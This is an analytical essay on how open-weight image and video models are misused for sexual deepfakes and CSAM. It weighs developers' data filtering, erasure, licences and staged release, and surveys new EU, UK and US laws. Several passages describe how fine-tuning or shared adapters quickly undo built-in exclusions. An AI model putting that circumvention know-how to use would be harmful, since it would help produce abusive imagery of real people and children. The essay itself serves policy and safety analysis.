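Developers may do more than they report, and Kamachee and colleagues read only documents in English. The researchers asked all ten developers for more information, but Alibaba and eight others did not reply. The makers of CogVideoX, another Chinese model, sent a brief note saying they had filtered some sexual material and tested for it.

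Companies that publish a model's weights don't always document its training data, even when they describe their safeguards. The European Open Source AI Index found no training code, scientific paper or list of data sources for FLUX.2. NVIDIA's card for one of the smaller FLUX.2 models, *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, lists the amount of training data and how it was collected and labelled as "undisclosed". The card makes users responsible for adding safeguards and obeying the law.

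### Tracing the models behind sexual video

Kamachee and colleagues wanted to know which video models people were using to make sexual deepfakes. Searching for the deepfakes themselves would have been legally risky and would have exposed the victims again, so the researchers counted sexual material of every kind and assumed that a model popular for one would be popular for the other. Their method had four steps:

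1. On Hugging Face, they found every general-purpose video model released since 2024 with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, and grouped them into ten families.
2. They searched for each family's name in three large Reddit forums for ordinary AI images and videos and three for sexual ones.
3. They did the same on Civitai and an archive of its models, with the filter for sexual content switched on and then off, and separately counted the videos on Civitai.
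4. For each family, they divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary results.

A ratio above 1 means a model is more popular for sexual material than for other material. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40.1% of the sexual results on Reddit and 15.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.5. Among adapted models on Civitai and the archive, it accounted for 62.0% of the sexual results and 41.2% of the others, a ratio of 1.5. Averaging over the sites, the researchers judged that four of the ten model families, including Wan and HunyuanVideo, were disproportionately used for sexual material.

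On Civitai's videos, however, Wan's ratio was only 1.04. Users had made 94.1% of the sexual videos and 90.6% of the ordinary ones with Wan, so its popularity for sexual videos on that site mainly reflected its popularity for videos in general.

Counting names is also a crude method. The search terms included "Cosmos", for a model made by NVIDIA, and searching an AI art forum for that word must also return many pictures of outer space. This would make Cosmos look more popular for ordinary uses than it is, and so lower its ratio. Some sexual videos also show invented or cartoon characters, although the researchers saw no sign that any of the ten models specialised in these.

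The method can therefore show that a few models supply most of the sexual video that people discuss and share, but it provides much weaker evidence about how many videos depict real people without their consent.

### How far the evidence shows cause

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers' decisions shape this pattern. If so, models from developers that filtered their data should tend to have low ratios. In the study, developers had reported filtering their data for one of the four model families that people used disproportionately for sexual material, and for three of the other six. The difference is in the expected direction, but with ten families it could easily be chance.

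Wan complicates the argument because Alibaba did report filtering. The researchers infer from Wan's popularity that the filter was not strong. They may well be right, but the argument is partly circular because they have no independent measure of how good any of the filters were. Wan may also be popular because its videos look better or because it's easier to run. The researchers acknowledge that developers disclosed too little for them to directly analyse how safeguards affected later harm.

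Kamachee and colleagues rely more heavily on the history of image models. OpenAI filtered the training data for DALL·E 2 and kept the model on its own computers, and they know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual deepfakes on a large scale. A few months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion without effective safeguards, and adapted versions soon became common tools for making sexual deepfakes. Because the companies differed in both their filtering and their release of the weights, the comparison can't show how much of the harm a better filter would have prevented if Stability AI had still published the weights.

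The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Those reports cover more than generated images, and AI use was also growing rapidly for other reasons.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the closest thing to a test of filtering alone, because Stability AI published its weights as well. Searches of Civitai for sexual images found at least 179,345 made with version 1 and 128 made with version 2. As with the number of adapters, part of the difference is because people hardly used version 2 for anything.

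This evidence suggests that learning about sexual content makes a model easier to misuse, and that people who want such material choose models that suit them. Nobody has measured how much abuse would disappear if the developer of a leading model filtered its data properly, and the amount would depend on which other models were available.

### Does an obstacle help if people can get past it?

Kamachee and colleagues criticize developers who train a realistic model without effectively filtering sexual content, add no adequate safeguards afterwards, and publish the weights. They conclude that such developers "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm". They don't oppose open weights in general, and they value them for research and for preventing a few companies from controlling the technology.

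One objection is that determined abusers will get what they want anyway, because anyone can fine-tune a filtered model or use Wan, which no one can withdraw. The researchers call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and answer it with evidence about online piracy. When search engines removed links to pirated material, legal sales rose by 11% to 14%, even though a persistent person could still find free copies. The researchers add that many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors, who may give up if it becomes difficult.

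The comparison with piracy is useful up to a point. People who can't find a pirated film can buy it, and people who can't easily make a deepfake may give up, which is a better outcome. But removing links affects everyone who searches, while an exclusion in a base model affects only the people who adapt it. Generating nudity is a general ability, so once one person has trained and posted an adapter that restores it, everyone else can download the adapter in seconds.

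A private person's likeness is different because nobody else is likely to have made an adapter of a particular schoolgirl. Each person who wants to abuse her picture therefore has to do some work himself, and each extra hour will discourage some of them. FLUX.2 and its successors have removed much of this work by accepting reference pictures. Because the user no longer needs an adapter for the face, it is more important for these models to refuse sexual pictures of real people.

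Commercial operators are a harder problem. In September 2023, 34 services offering sexual deepfakes had more than 24 million visitors in total, an average of about 700,000 each, according to a count by the research firm Graphika that Kamachee and colleagues cite. An operator of that size could easily afford to spend weeks restoring an ability that developers had excluded from a model, and its visitors could then use that ability without having to restore it themselves.

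An imperfect exclusion probably reduces misuse by amateurs working on their own machines, especially against people who aren't famous. It does much less to limit abilities that people can share as adapter files, unless the sites hosting those files remove them, and very little to limit misuse by businesses.

Kamachee and colleagues also cite stronger defences. One suppressed sexual content through up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on such content, while the model could still learn harmless subjects. The method's own developers reported that figure, and defences of this kind have usually done worse in outside tests.

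A developer could find out how much fine-tuning its safeguards withstand before publishing any weights. Kamachee and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, then lets users fine-tune it on the developer's computers, then perhaps publishes some of the network's layers, and only then releases all the weights. At each stage it could see what people tried to do and repair the model, which it can't do after a full release. None of the ten video developers reported deploying in stages or testing its model under fine-tuning. Staged deployment needs servers and staff, so it would be much harder for a volunteer project like the Open Model Initiative than for Alibaba.

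### What exclusions cost lawful users

Filtering out sexual content burdens people with legitimate reasons to use it, such as adults who make erotic art and painters and illustrators who study the nude. Kamachee and colleagues accept that sexual AI content has consensual and ethical uses, but they think building models for it responsibly would require training data from people who had consented and a serious effort to prevent abuse.

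When Stability AI filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, the model became worse at drawing people, which affected all its users. That side effect no longer seems inevitable. Black Forest Labs reports that its models rank among the most capable open-weight ones despite filtering and suppression, and people downloaded FLUX.2 [dev] about 223,000 times in one month. A model can rank well overall even if it has become worse at anatomy or swimwear, so there may be some undetected damage. Still, the restrictions now seem to affect mainly people who want the excluded material.

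Those people could fine-tune the ability to generate nudity back in, as Emad Mostaque suggested in 2022 and as the Open Model Initiative would have allowed. This is the most attractive part of the case for leaving values to whoever fine-tunes the model, since one base model can't suit both an adult artist and a school. But if the model has also learned to draw children, an artist has no reliable way to restore nudity without also restoring the ability to make CSAM.

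### Another person's deliberate act

Even if exclusions reduce misuse, a developer could still argue that the decision to make a sexual deepfake belongs only to the person who makes it.

People accept this argument in some everyday cases and reject it in others. Few would blame a shop that sold a kitchen knife for a later stabbing, but many would blame a pharmacy for a theft of morphine it had left unlocked overnight. The thief acted deliberately, but preventing theft is the purpose of a lock. The pharmacy's share of the blame does not reduce the thief's, so holding a developer partly responsible need not excuse anyone who misuses its model.

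Foreseeing a crime isn't enough to make someone responsible for it, since knife makers can foresee stabbings too. The pharmacy differs because it could have taken an easy precaution that would have made a difference without burdening honest customers. Whether a developer is more like the pharmacy or a knife maker depends on the precaution in question.

The case for screening training data for known CSAM is strong, because lists of hashes exist, checking against them costs little compared with training, and no lawful user loses anything. The case for filtering sexual content is less clear, because some users lose out and nobody has measured the benefit. But the harm is severe, and the developers of video models had seen what happened with image models three years earlier. Testing a model before release seems easy to justify for any company that can afford to train one.

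The case for holding developers responsible is weaker for artists' styles. A developer that advertises copying a style from a reference picture can foresee that people will imitate living illustrators. But many uses are innocent, such as an illustrator extending her own work, and people disagree about whether imitating a style wrongs the artist. The argument from foreseeable harm can't settle that disagreement, because it only works if people already agree on what counts as a harm.

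Developers can also compare their models with one another's. Black Forest Labs had Cinder test rival models to judge the "marginal risk" of its own, meaning the risk it would add to what was already available. This comparison is sensible for a single release, because if FLUX.2 is harder to misuse than models people can already download, publishing it may do little additional harm.

The marginal-risk test has a serious weakness as a general standard, because once one developer publishes a careless model, every later developer can point to it and claim to add no risk. Kamachee and colleagues warn that the cat-out-of-the-bag argument gives companies a pretext for a race to the bottom, and the marginal-risk test could do the same if companies measured themselves against the worst model available. The test also overlooks improvements in quality. A model that is slightly harder to misuse but produces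 far more convincing videos could still make matters worse.

Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a handful of developers and hosts serve many people who modify models and even more who use them. It is practical to expect more of developers, whatever their share of the blame, because a change by one developer can affect everyone downstream, while prosecuting individual users is slow. Casper and colleagues caution that long chains of modification, often across several countries, make it hard to establish who introduced a harmful ability.

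### What a licence can enforce

Developers often try to control later uses with a licence. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* forbids using the model to produce CSAM or sexual images of people without their consent, or to violate anyone's right to control the commercial use of their likeness. The same restrictions apply to fine-tuned versions, and anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence. Users must either run content filters or check pictures for unlawful material before sharing them. Krea, which makes the open-weight model Krea 2, counts human review and user reports as content filters in its licence.

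The FLUX licence also forbids people "to enable functionality disabled by" the model. Read literally, this ban would cover an artist who fine-tunes the model to draw lawful nudes. The ban conflicts with the Open Model Initiative's idea that people who adapt a model should decide for themselves what to add. Any breach ends the licence automatically, and Black Forest Labs can also end it at any time by giving notice. The initiative's founders had objected to similar terms for Stable Diffusion 3.

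Ending a licence does not delete the model from anyone's computer. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for open weights, and they're right about private individuals working at home, because the developer can't see what these users make and may not know they exist. People who download FLUX.2 [dev] from its official page have to share their contact details, but the licence lets them pass copies on to others who may never give the developer their names.

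The ten video models provide a little evidence on this. Licences mentioned intimate images made without consent for two of the four families that people used disproportionately for sexual material and for three of the other six. That is half of each group, so mentioning the problem in a licence made no visible difference.

Licences are more useful against businesses. A company that sells an app has customers, a payment processor and usually a web host, all of which the model's developer can contact. Black Forest Labs says it sends takedown requests to services that misuse its models, and that it may check at random whether known deployers are using filters. The ban on commercial use also helps, because charging for an app breaches this licence and is easy to prove, even though it may be hard to prove that the people in the app's pictures did not consent.

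The people the restrictions are meant to protect can't enforce them, however. The licence states that it gives no rights to third parties, so a woman depicted in a deepfake would have to persuade Black Forest Labs to act or rely on other laws. The licence does protect the company, because users have to cover its losses if someone brings a claim over what they did with the model. That promise is worth very little from an anonymous hobbyist compared with a large firm.

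Some users reject these restrictions on principle. *Why Saying "Free Software" But Adding Vague Restrictions is Useless*, a post on Hugging Face about the list of prohibited uses for an earlier FLUX model, argues that decent people don't need such rules and criminals will ignore them, so crimes should be left to the police and the courts. This is a fair objection to relying on a licence to stop individual criminals, but it overlooks businesses, many of which have a reason to comply because they could lose their web host over a breach of contract.

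The model that the post complained about had an Apache 2.0 licence, an open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. Black Forest Labs chose the same licence for its smallest FLUX.2 models, which have 4 billion parameters. One of them is a base model meant for fine-tuning. A copy of Black Forest Labs' card for that model, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, states that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence. The company says its usage policy covers all FLUX models and their derivatives, but it is doubtful whether the policy could bind someone who received this model under Apache terms alone.

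Black Forest Labs expects its small models to be the most widely used on people's own computers, and they had the fewest failures in Cinder's tests. The company has given up the right to object to most uses of the 4-billion-parameter versions and is relying on the exclusions it built into their weights. It has not reported testing whether fine-tuning undoes those exclusions.

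## What the law asks of developers, fine-tuners, hosts and users

Laws can bind people who never accepted a developer's licence, but most assign duties by role, and one person can have several roles. A hobbyist who trains an adapter, makes pictures with it and posts them is a fine-tuner, a user and a publisher, and different rules apply to each. The rules are also very new; the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes and CSAM began to apply on 2 December 2026.

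### Developers: documents, not abilities

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other people build into their own products. According to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, by the law firm Cooley, these duties took effect in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

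The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 normally treat a model that turns text into images or video as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a processor performs. An A100 processor can do about 312 trillion of these a second in theory, and perhaps 125 trillion in practice. At the practical rate, the 192,000 processor-hours of training for Microsoft's Lens come to about 0.86 × 10²³ operations, just under the threshold. Slightly more efficient use of the processors would put it over.

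Developers above the line have four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners who have opted out of data mining
- publish a summary of the training content, as Black Forest Labs did for FLUX 3

Releasing a model openly exempts its developer from the first two duties, but not from the copyright policy or the public summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model whose licence forbids commercial use does not qualify for the exemption. FLUX.2 [dev] has such a licence, so it gets no exemption, but the smaller FLUX.2 models released under the Apache licence can qualify.

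None of the four duties requires a developer to leave out an artist's name or a person's face. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious dangers, and releasing a model openly does not exempt them from any of these duties. But the Act presumes such risk only above 10²⁵ operations, more than a hundred times the computation used for Lens.

### The EU's ban on sexual-image tools

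The ban does concern what a system can produce. In July, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act. It covers CSAM, and it covers realistic pictures, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It doesn't cover harmless portraits, cartoonish nudes or nudes of people who don't exist, so it is much narrower than the Open Model Initiative's exclusion of all unconsented likenesses.

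Under the amended article, which EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, publishes in full, a company may not supply an AI system in either of two cases:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
2. Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct reported misuse.

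A service that advertises undressing people clearly falls under the first case. Most developers of general image models have to worry about the second, and it raises two difficulties for open weights.

One question is whether publishing weights counts as supplying a system. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026), Henrik Alexandersson of the Swedish internet-freedom group Femte juli notes that the Act's usual exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to banned practices. He thinks the ban may cover someone who modifies a general model and offers a finished system for making the forbidden material, but he finds it unclear whether the ban covers distributing weights alone. The regulation's introductory notes mention open-source releases in discussing which corrections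 a provider can reasonably make, so the legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some open releases.

The other difficulty is that the regulation does not define a significant technical modification. Loading an adapter that someone else has posted is hard to call significant, because it takes seconds and no skill. Training a new one takes more effort, but Creţu and colleagues needed less than half an hour to restore most of a filtered model's ability to depict children. If regulators treat any fine-tuning as significant, developers only have to make the model safe as released. Otherwise, developers will have to show that their safeguards survive at least some fine-tuning, which few have tested.

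Someone can try to misuse a model such as FLUX.2, which accepts a photograph of a person as a reference, without modifying it. If the model counts as a system, its safeguards have to be adequate on the day of release. The notes list data cleaning first among the possible safeguards, then refusal training and filters on prompts and pictures. Under the notes, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Black Forest Labs has published its failure rates only relative to a competitor's, and regulators could reasonably want the absolute figures. Developers whose reports mention no safeguards would have much more to explain to regulators.

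The ban applies to foreign companies that supply the EU market. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, so the company can argue that it doesn't supply those markets, although anyone there can still find the weights.

The ban covers users only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material, and the notes expressly exclude accidental results. It is doubtful that the ban applies to private individuals, although Alexandersson writes that it does. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer", which the 2026 amendment did not change, excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a neighbour at home has therefore probably not broken the AI Act, though he may have broken other laws.

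According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court, whereas the FLUX licence gives the people depicted no rights. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

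Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can take on a developer's duties under the AI Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold for fine-tuning computation at one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is one third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². This fallback threshold is a hundred times higher if the original model has systemic risk.

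At 125 trillion operations a second, an A100 performs 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour:

3.3 × 10²² / (4.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 74,000 hours

That is almost eight and a half years on one processor. The longest training time Equestria Daily gave for its pony-style adapters was half a day. Twelve hours on an A100, which is faster than the gaming cards those hobbyists used, is about 1/6,000 of the threshold, and five minutes of DreamBooth is about 1/900,000. Even the Civitai user who uploaded 975 celebrity models would have used less than a sixth of the threshold at 12 hours per model, and the models would not be added together under the guidelines anyway.

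A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. The threshold makes sense for documentation because it spares thousands of hobbyists from filing compliance documents. But it has almost nothing to do with harm, because training a model to produce a recognisable likeness takes about twenty pictures and very little computation.

The ban on sexual-image tools has no compute threshold, so an adapter isn't exempt for being small, but the ban does have a commercial condition. Under the AI Act, a company places a system on the market when it supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for it. A site that sells access to an undressing tool built on an adapter meets that condition. Someone who posts the adapter as a free hobby project may not. It is also unclear whether an adapter counts as a system, since it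 does nothing without its base model.

### Tools made to produce CSAM

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating CSAM. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both a fine-tuned model and an adapter file. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence also covers tools for making certain drawings and other images that don't look like photographs.

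Liability depends on what someone made or adapted a tool for, which protects developers of general models and should also protect an illustrator who trains an adapter on ordinary drawings of children. People accused of possessing or supplying a tool, but not those accused of making or adapting one, can argue that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was.

A host is not guilty of storing a user's upload if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it once it finds out. This is a reasonable rule for a site with hundreds of thousands of adapters, but it gives a careless host little reason to check them. A host that runs a detector such as Gaussian probing may learn things that oblige it to act, while one that never checks keeps its protection. The Act addresses this only in extreme cases, through a separate offence of running, maintaining or moderating an online service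 with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, which carries up to ten years in prison. Managers who consent to either offence can be personally guilty, including managers of volunteer projects and other groups that never registered as companies.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the official copy of 25 August still marked both offences as not in force. Until those offences take effect, British prosecutors have to rely mainly on older laws against making, possessing and sharing the images.

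The EU is moving in the same direction more slowly. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026) reports that a revised directive will make it a crime to design, adapt, distribute or supply AI systems for child sexual abuse. Parliament and governments reached a provisional deal in June. They had not formally adopted it by 2 December, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from INHOPE, the association of hotlines that take reports of child sexual abuse material. After adoption, each member state will have to write it into national law.

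American federal law focuses on the images themselves. It bans child sexual abuse images that are computer-generated but indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and those altered to appear to show an identifiable child. A separate statute covers obscene images of minors, including drawings, whether or not the child exists. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on images that appeared to show minors, because it also covered speech that was neither obscene nor made by abusing a child.

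The law on possession at home is less settled. In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of minors. In February 2025 the judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on an old ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material, but let the production and distribution charges go ahead. The government appealed.

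None of these federal laws specifically targets models or adapters. A prosecutor might argue that a model's weights count as a picture, because the legal definition includes stored data that a computer can convert into one. This would stretch the definition, since the weights can produce countless pictures and nobody can say which of them the file "contains". The argument seems to be untested.

### Testing a model lawfully

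Testing a model directly for CSAM is illegal in the United States, even for safety research. Federal law provides a defence for people who hold fewer than three such images and promptly destroy or report them, but testers who need hundreds of attempts cannot rely on it.

The UK has chosen to let ministers authorise testers. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reported that the amendment proposing this would let child-safety charities and technology companies check models before release. It noted that criminal liability had until then kept developers from running such tests, so authorities could remove images only after someone had made and shared them. In the final Act, the proposal became the Technology Testing Defence. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, it lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess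 image generators for purposes such as testing what the generators can do. The Act therefore authorises no company by itself, and a developer can't rely on good intentions before the minister has used this power.

The EU's ban makes an exception where national law recognises a defence for acting with legal authority, and the regulation's notes give attempts to test a system's compliance as an example. Whether a developer could test its model directly therefore depends on the member state's law. In a country without such a defence, the developer would have to use less direct methods to show that its safeguards work.

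Authorised testing would measure how often a particular model produces CSAM when someone tries, which tests using lawful stand-ins such as glasses can't do. For open-weight models, it would be most useful if testers also fine-tuned them, since abusers do. Fine-tuning a model for this purpose would fall under the offence of adapting one, so the authorisation would need to cover adaptation as well as possession.

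### Likenesses: mostly a matter for publishers and hosts

Most laws on pictures of adults apply first to the person who shares the image. The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual picture of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the person depicted is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that carry users' content have also had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

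The Act puts no duty on the developer of the model. It also does not cover adapters, because an adapter is not a picture. A site that hosts both adapters and pictures would have to take down a sexual deepfake of an actress but could keep the adapter used to make it, unless another law prohibited the adapter or a payment company objected.

Two other federal bills would go further. The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, and the NO FAKES Act would give everyone a right over realistic digital copies of their face and voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which is already law, makes people liable for distributing software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. That description fits a celebrity adapter much better than a base model.

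| Measure | Maker of the model or tool | Host | Person who makes or shares the image | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Not covered | Must remove pictures within 48 hours of a request | Crime to publish | Signed May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act (US bill) | Not covered | Not its target | Could be sued | Senate passed it in January 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | Liable if the tool is mainly for copying particular people | Would have to remove copies after notice | Could be sued | Introduced in its current form in April 2025 |
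| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Liable if the tool is mainly for unauthorised likenesses | Liable if it distributes such a tool | Can be sued | In force since July 2024 |
| AI Act ban (EU) | Covered if sexual deepfakes are the purpose, or safeguards are inadequate | Not its target | Covers professional users who intend it | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| Crime and Policing Act (UK) | Crime to supply tools for intimate images | Must remove pictures within 48 hours | Covered by other laws | Enacted April 2026 |

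The British entries come from the law firm Osborne Clarke, which adds that people who fail to comply with the removal duty can be personally liable. Other UK laws already make it a crime to share a sexual deepfake of an adult and, since February 2026, to create one, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. These laws cover the man in the neighbour example, whom the AI Act probably does not cover.

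A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. The directive does not cover making a deepfake and keeping it private, though some countries' own laws go further.

The EU also has no fixed deadline for hosts. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50, of whom 46 were women. The 50 include members whose names appeared only in leftover search results or on pages advertising undressing tools. Eight members, all women, had manipulated pictures of themselves online at the time. *Targeted and Ignored* criticises the EU's rules because they apply after the harm is done, rely on victims to find the pictures, and are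 strictest for the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites. It calls for enforcement of the new ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models too.

Harmless likenesses get much less protection. In many countries people can object to advertisers using their faces, and European data-protection and image rights may help others. But none of the sexual-deepfake laws would stop someone from posting an adapter that draws an actor in a business suit. Civitai went well beyond what these laws required when it removed all models of real people.

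### Styles, and whether a model is a copy

An artist who wants to stop imitations of their style has a harder legal case than a person shown in a deepfake. Copyright protects particular works, not styles, so a new picture infringes only if it copies enough of what is original in an existing one. Anyone may paint wheat fields in thick, swirling strokes, for example. If the law protected a style, the first artist to use it could block everyone who came later, including people who arrived at it independently.

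Artists have therefore sued over the copying of their pictures. Developers and fine-tuners both copy pictures to train on them, and whether that is lawful depends on the country. American developers rely on fair use. The EU allows commercial data mining unless the owner has opted out, and an opt-out covers the artist's works but not her name or style.

A second argument, that a model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on, could affect many more people. If this is correct, everyone who shares the weights is distributing copies, including hosts and fine-tuners who never handled the original pictures.

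The High Court in London rejected this argument in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in the UK, but it still argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion was not one, because its weights did not store any of Getty's pictures and never had. Getty won only a small part of its case, on trade marks, because some early versions had reproduced its watermarks. In December 2025 it received permission to appeal the ruling on infringing copies.

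A week after that judgment, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics, because they could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word from simple prompts. The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because the German court had evidence that particular works had been memorised, while the English judge was considering a model as a whole. An adapter trained intensively on eleven paintings might well memorise some of them, so it could be a copy even if its base model isn't.

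The main US case about artists is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which the illustrator Sarah Andersen and two other artists brought in January 2023. Greg Rutkowski joined later. In August 2024 the judge allowed the central copyright claims to proceed, including the claim that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of the artists' works and that distributing it therefore infringes. He found this argument plausible enough to need evidence, but did not decide whether it was right or whether fair use would excuse the copying.

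The same ruling suggests that artists' names may matter legally even though their styles don't. Midjourney had circulated a list of thousands of artists whose styles its service could imitate, and the judge let the artists pursue a claim that this falsely implied their endorsement. Leaving artists' names out of a model reduces the developer's risk of that kind of claim, but not of a claim over copying, because the pictures are still in the training data.

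### Easy targets and gaps

People who publish sexual deepfakes are in principle the easiest to charge, because the act is specific and the picture is evidence, but many of them are anonymous. Companies are easier to find, especially if they advertise a forbidden use and take payments. Even so, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still reachable in the EU a day or so after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the law, but it shows that a ban does not automatically take sites offline.

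The Commission first wrote to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. These companies are likely to respond because they have offices, lawyers and a great deal to lose. None of them is primarily a site for sharing models, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer with an adapter they have already downloaded doesn't need an app store or a search engine.

Developers of base models are just as easy to find, but their liability is much less certain. A developer that releases a model capable of sexual deepfakes without building in safeguards now faces a real legal risk in the EU, but one that filters its training data and suppresses whatever capability remains has a good defence, even if someone else undoes those safeguards in half an hour.

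Nobody is clearly liable when an exclusion fails by accident. Suppose a developer erases nudity from a model, and a woman fine-tunes it on four pictures of her dog and posts the result. Her fine-tuning has weakened the erasure, so a man who downloads her version and asks for a portrait of an actress gets a nude. The developer can argue that the fine-tuning was a significant modification. The woman used a tiny fraction of the computation that would make her a provider, and she didn't intend to restore nudity. The host didn't know the erasure had weakened, and the man asked only for a portrait. If he deletes the picture, there may be no case against anyone, and the next person to download the model can get the same result.
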